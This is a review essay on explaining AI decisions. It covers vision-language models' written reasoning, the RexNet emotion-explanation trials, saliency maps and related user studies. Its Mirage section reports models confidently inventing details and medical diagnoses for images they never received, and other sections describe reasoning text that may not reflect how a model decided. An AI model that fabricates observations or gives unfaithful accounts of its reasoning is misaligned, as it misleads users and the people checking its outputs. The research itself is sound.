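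Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a model that describes an image before answering still has the image when it answers, so it could use the description, the image, or both. Suppose it writes that a puma has four legs and then answers "four". Researchers can change the text to "five legs" and see whether the answer changes. They can keep the text and change the image to see whether the model still uses the image. Or they can withhold the image from the start to see whether the description depended on it.

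### Changing the text

Li and Zhang (2026), in *GEASS*, had models describe a picture, then gave them the description along with the picture and a question. Some questions were about the whole scene and others about a small object in it. For a small model trained to reason in words, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Text added to the picture | Whole scene | Small object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 68.0 |
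| The model's own description | 67.4 | 58.4 |
| The same words in random order | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| A description of another picture | 62.8 | 65.3 |

The answers depended on what was in the description, which helped with one kind of question and hurt with the other. In one case, the model could identify the colour of the cap on a milk jug, but not after it was given a description that didn't mention the cap. Li and Zhang found that descriptions drew the model's attention away from the picture. When they shifted attention back, the model recovered much of its accuracy on small objects.

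Some models also include pictures in their reasoning. They zoom in on part of the image and add the enlarged piece to their steps, which looks very much like selecting. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two such models in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. Replacing the enlarged pieces with the wrong parts of the image hardly changed accuracy, while adding mistakes to the written steps changed it a lot.

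The written steps therefore seem to have determined much of the decision, and the zooming seems to have contributed little. The models still had the whole original image, though, so they may have detected that a piece was useless and used the original instead. Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in whether or not they chose the right place. They got better results by rewarding the models for choosing pieces that contained enough to answer the question and little else.

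### Taking the picture away halfway through

The best evidence that a model can base a decision on its written steps comes from *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to count objects of a given colour in one quarter of an artificial scene. At different points in the model's written answer, they either blocked its access to the image or replaced the stored image data with data from a scene with a different count.

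Before the model had written down the colours it needed, blocking the image lowered accuracy, and the swap moved answers towards the count in the other scene. Once it had written the colours, neither change had a clear effect. We would expect this if the model took the colours from the image, wrote them down, and then counted from what it had written.

Osaka and colleagues caution that the model may have settled on an answer by the time it had written the colours, in which case the notes accompanied the decision but didn't cause it. They have shown the pattern for only one model and one artificial task. But they also found that supplying a full description made the model much less dependent on the image, while a description that left out the colours generally didn't. This supports the idea that the relevant words help determine the answer.

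The model's answers depended on more than the words, however. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the same opening for its answer in two conditions and then blocked the image. Blocking it lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points when the model had been able to use the image while processing the question, and by 14 points when it hadn't. The visible text was identical, so someone reading only the text couldn't have known that the model was using different information in the two conditions.

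### Describing a picture that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about pictures to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying the pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in a chest x-ray. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time instead of pointing out that the picture was missing. With the extra instructions common in AI tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

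The descriptions could be very specific, down to the number on a car's licence plate. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from medical images that were missing, it reported diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. If a patient's photo fails to upload, the doctor could still see a detailed description and a reasoned diagnosis.

Without the images, the models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests. Some of that accuracy is luck. On one test with four options per question, random guessing would get 25% right, while GPT-5.1 got 48% without images and 76% with them. The questions also contain clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest x-rays, and without the images it outscored both the leading models and radiologists.

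GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works differently when it proceeds as if it had an image, though being told to guess may also just make it less thorough. They have shown that a convincing description is no evidence that a model used an image, but they don't claim that models ignore images they do receive.

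It is harder to tell whether a model is using a picture that it has. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's responses with and without the picture. If they match, the model may not have needed the picture. But they can also match because the picture shows what one would expect, so an altered picture, like the one of the five-legged puma, is a better test.

### Do written steps lead to better answers?

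A model can describe a picture wrongly and still answer correctly. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used other AI models to check each descriptive step against the picture, and had the original model rewrite the steps that didn't match. This reduced false descriptions while keeping accuracy about the same. That helps anyone who reads the steps, but it also suggests that many of the false ones hadn't affected the answer. Uppaal and colleagues call a step "faithful" if it matches the picture, but such a step can still play no part in the decision.

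Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked four models to classify pictures after seeing a few labelled examples. The models gave either the label alone or the label with one of four kinds of explanation, ranging in formality from ordinary sentences to formal logic. Average accuracy was 93.8% with no explanation and 90.1% with explanations in formal logic.

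Most of that drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three fell by less than one percentage point on average. Explaining in ordinary sentences barely lowered accuracy, and two of the four models were slightly more accurate when they did it. Llama 4 Scout improved from 76.4% to 86.1% on pictures of textures when it had to use formal logic. These results are a reason to avoid requiring formal logic from a small model, but only weak evidence that explaining makes models worse in general.

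Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also found that models were more often right when their explanations named features that distinguished the chosen category from the others. Naming such features may help a model decide. But some pictures show these features more clearly, which would make them easier both to classify and to explain.

On ordinary photographs, Osaka and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B was no better at counting when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. However, the model still needed the image while writing out its steps, whereas for a direct answer it needed the image only while processing the question. Asking for steps can therefore change how a model reaches its answer without improving the answer.

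### Turning a description into a bottleneck

Engineers could have one model describe the picture and give only that text to a second model, which produces the answer. The answer would then depend on the picture only through words that people can read and correct. Blocking a single model's access to the picture partway through isn't enough, because the model keeps information from before the block.

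This design would have the same weakness as a short list of concepts. A description that leaves out the milk jug's cap can't help answer a question about the cap's colour, just as a list of 40 parts can't distinguish 158 categories. Giving the first model the question before it writes could lead it to mention the cap, but the model could then also work out the answer first and describe whatever supports it.

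## Do staged explanations give people what they need?

An explanation can list a model's steps correctly and still not answer a person's question. Someone who asks why the software labeled a voice "surprised" may only want to know why it didn't label it "happy."

### What people ask for

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to one another. The review covered more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). Miller highlighted four findings that he thought most AI researchers were unaware of:

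- People ask why one thing happened rather than another.
- They expect a few selected causes and almost never a complete list.
- They find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause.
- They explain things in conversation, taking account of what the other person already believes.

People tend to ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Such questions can also be easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that one only needs to know the difference between the two cases. Suppose a voice is loud and fast but not very shrill. Its loudness and speed may have helped the software choose "surprised", but they would have counted towards "happy" as well. Mentioning the shrillness is enough to explain why the label wasn't "happy".

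*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories can deal with contrasts anyway. That dispute is about what an explanation is, whereas someone designing software only needs to know that people often ask contrastive questions.

RexNet meets some of these expectations. Its comparison voices and cues answer contrastive questions. But it lists all six cues, even those that are similar in both voices, so listeners must do much of the selecting themselves. It also learned its comparison words from typical differences between emotions, so "lower shrillness than happy" may be closer to a statistical generalisation than a cause.

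The four findings are good reasons to give people contrasts and to keep explanations short. But none of them is about perceptual stages, so they don't favour the order select, organise, interpret over any other.

### Which parts of RexNet's explanation helped?

Zhang and Lim interviewed 14 people, who thought aloud while they used RexNet. Each person listened to three recordings and named the emotion in each. They then saw RexNet's label, with or without parts of the explanation, and could change their answer.

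Most people could follow the coloured bar, and one said it highlighted the same word they had found important. But another thought it showed the rise and fall of the speaker's tone, and a third replayed the highlighted part and decided the highlighting was wrong. Many people called the comparison voices intuitive, but the voices didn't always lead them to the right answer. One person compared a sad voice with neutral, sad and happy versions and chose neutral. Some used the cues to confirm a judgement, while one disagreed with RexNet's cue that a happy and a surprised voice had a similar speaking rate.

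For the larger trial, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a recording. That left about 32 people in each of five groups, which differed in the parts of the explanation they received. Everyone practised on eight recordings and saw the correct answers afterwards, then labelled 16 more without seeing RexNet's label. Zhang and Lim hid the label because pilot participants tended to copy it. Participants gave each emotion a percentage, such as 70% neutral, 20% angry and 10% surprised, and the main measure was the percentage they gave the correct emotion.

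The table compares each group with the group that had no explanation. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. Zhang and Lim used a strict threshold of .005 because many comparisons increase the risk of a chance finding.

| Parts of the explanation | Labelling | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured bar | no clear improvement | higher, but not below the threshold (p = .044) |
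| Comparison voices | better, but not below the threshold (p = .016) | higher |
| Comparison voices and cues | better (p = .0007) | higher |
| Coloured bar, comparison voices and cues | no clear improvement | higher |

The complete explanation, which comes closest to the stages of selecting, organising and interpreting, didn't clearly improve people's answers. Zhang and Lim suspect it gave people too much to take in. When participants described how they had used it, none explicitly mentioned combining several parts, and one was unsure how to apply it all.

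These p-values come from comparing each group only with the people who had no explanation, so they don't establish that the cues added something to the voices or that the bar then cancelled it out. With about 32 people per group, voices alone could easily miss the significance threshold and voices with cues could pass it, even if the cues made no difference. To show that the cues helped, Zhang and Lim would have to compare those two groups directly.

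People's unaided skill and the emotion in the recording both predicted their later answers much better than the type of explanation did. In the practice session, before they had any help, people labelled about half the recordings correctly, but individual scores varied widely. Zhang and Lim note that most people are already good at hearing emotion, so explanations might help more with unfamiliar sounds, such as a faulty engine.

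### Did people understand RexNet or just hear better?

The main limit of the trial is that Zhang and Lim used only recordings that RexNet had labelled correctly. For these, RexNet's label is the emotion the actor intended, so someone who had learned to predict RexNet would give the same answers as someone who had only become better at hearing emotion. Recordings that RexNet gets wrong would distinguish these two people. If RexNet labels a sad voice calm, a person who understands RexNet should predict "calm", while a person who only hears emotion well should say "sad".

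Some comments suggest that people were mainly matching sounds. One participant narrowed down the possible emotions, listened to the comparison voice for each, and gave the highest percentage to the closest match. Zhang and Lim used real recordings of the same actor as comparison voices, so anyone could do this without AI, using a folder of labelled recordings.

RexNet works out its comparison words partly from its own label, so these cues may also have given participants hints about the label that Zhang and Lim were hiding.

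The trial is reasonable evidence that voices with cues can help people recognise emotion, which might be all a language learner wants. It is much weaker evidence that the explanation helped people understand how RexNet decides.

Participants also judged whether each cue was higher or lower in one voice than in another. They were most accurate for speaking rate and shrillness, and least accurate for pauses and pitch range. A listener can therefore check some lines of RexNet's explanation by ear much more easily than others.

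### How people read a saliency map

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) asked people to guess which of two labels an image network had chosen for each of 89 pictures. The network had labelled 30 of the pictures correctly and 59 incorrectly. One group of 41 people saw only the pictures, and another group of 46 also saw a saliency map for each picture.

Without a map, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time, although it was right for only 34% of the pictures. Yang and colleagues think people assume that an AI will decide as they would themselves. When people see a map, they compare it with the regions they would have pointed to. The researchers express this with Bayes' rule:

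final odds = odds before the map × (fit with one label ÷ fit with the other)

fit = e^(−λ(1 − similarity))

The similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the network's map matches the regions that people outline for a label, and λ sets how heavily a poor match counts.

Suppose a picture could show a toaster or a quill, and a woman is 70% sure that the network labelled it "toaster". The map's similarity is 0.8 to the region she would outline for a quill and 0.2 to the one for a toaster. If λ is 4, the map multiplies her odds for "quill" by about 11. Those odds rise from 3/7 to about 4.7 to 1, so she now thinks the network probably labelled it "quill".

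To measure similarity, Yang and colleagues had other people outline the regions they thought mattered for each label. The theory's predictions correlated with people's actual guesses at 0.86. Part of that correlation comes from the starting odds, which the researchers took from the group without maps, but the predictions were significantly better than those odds alone.

The maps improved the accuracy of people's guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but reduced it by about 3 points when the network was right. A network can choose the right label while relying on an odd part of the picture, and the map then leads people to expect a mistake. People guessed less accurately with the map for 33 of the 89 pictures.

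RexNet's coloured bar might still help people notice mistakes. Zhang and Lim tested it only on correct labels, where the maps in the picture experiment didn't help either. However, a highlighted patch of a photograph is easier to make sense of than a highlighted moment of speech.

The 73% figure also suggests a risk. If people already assume that the AI thinks as they do, an explanation that follows the stages of human perception may strengthen that belief even when it is false. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

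### Knowing what counts for and against

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) examined how people reason with explanations of AI decisions based on tables of data. In one task, people predicted whether an AI would rate a wine as high or low quality from attributes such as its alcohol and acidity. One group saw how important each attribute was to the AI's decision, and another also saw whether it counted for or against. A third group saw no explanation.

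The researchers identified several ways of reasoning by listening to 20 students think aloud. They turned these into computer models and, for each of 335 people online, looked for the model that best fitted that person's answers.

People who saw only the importance of each attribute reasoned in different ways. Between 37% and 39% seemed to recall which way each attribute usually pushed the decision and then add up these effects. This strategy worked best. Between 18% and 37% looked for an earlier case with similar values for the important attributes, and 22% to 35% apparently ignored the explanation.

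When people could also see the direction, everyone except those who seemed to be guessing gave answers that fitted the strategy of adding up. Suppose alcohol counts 0.4 towards high quality, while acidity and sulphates count 0.2 and 0.1 against it. The total is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the AI probably chose high quality. A person who sees only 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 has to remember the directions.

RexNet's coloured bar also leaves out evidence against the label. It can show that the word "door" counted towards "surprised", but not that another word counted against it. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this omission may make saliency maps harder to interpret.

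Asking people to predict the AI's answer is a better test than asking them whether they understand, but they can pass it without knowing why alcohol counts towards quality. They only need to add up the scores, which nearly repeats the AI's own calculation. When the researchers took the signed scores away, only 32% to 65% of people still seemed to add up evidence for and against. Even so, people who had practised with explanations generally predicted better than those who had never had any, so they had learned something that lasted for at least the session.

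### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. An applicant had scored 31. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time:

- how much each factor had contributed to the score
- the smallest changes that would have produced a better score
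- curves showing how the score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same

For each explanation, they answered the same four questions, such as which three factors had the biggest impact and what the applicant could change to score 50. No explanation contained all four answers.

People generally understood what an explanation contained. When it didn't contain the answer they needed, they usually didn't notice and inferred one from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine thought the factors in the smallest set of changes must have been the most important for the original score. This doesn't follow, because years of late payments might have lowered the score the most even if closing one loan was the easiest way to raise it. All nine also tried to judge importance from the curves, for example by treating the steepest one as the most important.

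Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People often kept to the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm it. A chatbot that supplied the appropriate explanation didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that also pointed out why the first explanation couldn't answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

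Staged explanations may be especially easy to over-interpret, because each part seems to lead to the next. If RexNet highlights "door" and lists shrillness as lower than for "happy", a listener may conclude that the speaker said "door" less shrilly and that this produced the label. But RexNet gives one set of cues for the whole recording, and its label also depends on information that isn't in the cues. A short note about these limits might prevent more misunderstanding than adding another part to the explanation.

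### Feeling informed and being informed

According to Speith et al., progress on explaining AI suffers because it is unclear what it means to understand an AI system. Many researchers ask people how well they understand a system, but people's ratings can differ from how well they do when tested. For example, people rated RexNet's complete explanation as helpful even though it didn't clearly improve their answers. They were also about equally confident whichever explanation they had.

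In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether AI-written text can make technical explanations easier to follow. They showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps explaining AI predictions, with and without a description by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the descriptions, the average rating for "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The people with the least experience of such charts gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 passed every attention and honesty check, but their results were similar.

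Truss and colleagues asked people how well they felt they understood the models, but didn't test whether they actually understood them better. Their statistical analysis links nearly all of the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other.

The text may also have raised trust without improving understanding. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. For a heatmap of a circuit board, it wrote that such heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Anyone might trust a prediction more after reading that, without learning how the model had made it, and more trust is only an improvement if it is warranted.

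### Different people need different explanations

The inspectors' results come from an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues. With heatmaps, inspectors also found 93% of defects instead of 82%, and they worked no more slowly. This is much better than anything the coloured bar achieved. An inspector knows what a good circuit board looks like, so she may only need to know where to look, while a listener who replays a highlighted word may still not know what to listen for.

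*Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) argues that heatmaps provide little value to people unfamiliar with deep learning. The inspectors give reason to doubt that this is generally true, since they needed to know about circuit boards rather than deep learning. But the paper usefully proposes that AI should explain images as experts do when they talk to one another, to apprentices and to novices.

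A cardiologist who hears the murmur of a narrowed aortic valve might describe its shape and timing to a colleague in a few words. She might take a student through it step by step, starting with where to listen and ending with what the sound means. A patient may only want to know that the valve has become stiff. A staged explanation suits the student best, because the student has to learn the steps.

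Pazzani and colleagues also propose a Turing test for explanations. If passing means that people can't tell the AI's explanation from an expert's, the test would measure how plausible an explanation is. An AI could pass it with an entirely unfaithful explanation.

An auditor needs almost the opposite, because they have to find out if a voice system relies on a hum in the studio, even though no ordinary user would think to ask about it. A list of six familiar cues could make that harder. The auditor also needs access to the system to test it. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) points out that most of the popular apps it discusses for blind and deaf people are proprietary, so outside auditors can't analyse their models.

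The users of these apps have a further problem, which Choudhury calls a perceptual gap. A blind person who uses an app to identify an object in a photo can't see a heatmap of it, and the confidence percentage that existing apps tend to give instead explains very little. Choudhury searched four major publication venues for work on explaining AI to people with sensory disabilities and found only five relevant papers, plus five from elsewhere, though the keyword search may have missed some.

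Choudhury thinks the gap is smaller for deaf people, because many explanations of sound are already visual and reading is faster than listening. RexNet is a partial exception, because a deaf user could see the coloured bar and read the cues but couldn't use the comparison voices, which both of the more successful versions included. A blind user could hear the voices but would need the bar in another form, such as a replay of the highlighted moments.

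Choudhury's main suggestion is to give people explanations they can check with another sense. If an app identifies an object as a blue mug, a blind person can feel for a handle but can't check the colour. An explanation that mentions the handle is therefore more useful to her. But the app may have relied mainly on the colour, in which case the more useful explanation is also less faithful.

### Can an explanation be useful if it isn't accurate?

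Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, recounts critics' complaints that explanations added to a finished model conflict with one another, are necessarily false and can be manipulated. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations "must be wrong", and that people should stop making high-stakes decisions with models that need them. Boris Babic and colleagues called the explanations "fool's gold" in 2021 because they can leave people with a false impression of understanding.

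LIME is a common target of criticism. It makes many small changes to an input, such as greying out parts of a photo, and records how the model's output changes. It then finds a simple weighted sum that gives nearly the same answers as the model for similar inputs, and shows the user which features have the largest weights. The model may calculate its answers very differently, and the two will sometimes disagree, since if the sum always matched the model, people could use the sum instead.

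The best reply is that scientists also use descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law is an example:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law falsely treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. But it correctly predicts that halving the volume at a constant temperature will roughly double the pressure under ordinary conditions. Someone who learns the law understands gases better.

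Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*, and some are far more extreme. To explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists have used models with an infinite number of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, making it easier to see how a bat gains in the long run by returning favours.

An explanation of AI can help in the same way. In a well-known example, LIME showed that a model relied on background snow to tell wolves from huskies. The explanation greatly simplified the model, but it was enough to predict that the model would have trouble with a husky in the snow.

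Other simplifications do damage. *SIDEs* describes a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. As a result, it overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later dropped the limit.

The gas law and the nitrogen model are both false, so falsehood alone can't explain what is wrong with the nitrogen model. The problem is probably that its falsehood changes the answer to the question people are asking. The gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, which barely affects the pressure of an ordinary gas. But when the nitrogen model cuts off road pollution at 5 km, it greatly changes how much of the pollution seems to come from roads.

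By this standard, an explanation of a voice network could be good even if it left out nearly all of the network's calculations. If the explanation names pitch range as the reason for "surprised", flattening the pitch should usually change the label. But the explanation can't leave out the studio hum if the hum is why the network chose "surprised" over "happy".

*Explaining Explanations in AI* also compares explanations of AI with scientific models, but sees the similarity as a reason to doubt that most of these explanations provide understanding. It makes an exception for counterfactual explanations.

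Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, such as at very high pressure, but the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed didn't know the limits of the explanations they saw and filled the gaps with their own assumptions. This difference supports the doubters. Experts may not know these limits either, since LIME and similar methods often differ on which features mattered most. Truss and colleagues cite research in which incorrect explanations of correct advice led people to adopt flawed reasoning, which they kept after they stopped working with the AI.

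A staged explanation can simplify a model's process, but it can also get the order of the steps wrong. This does little harm to a student learning to recognise emotions, since she can study the cues first and the label second even if the software worked in a different order. But if a call centre used such software to judge its staff, an employee it marked as angry would want to know the real reason, because she would need it to challenge the decision effectively.
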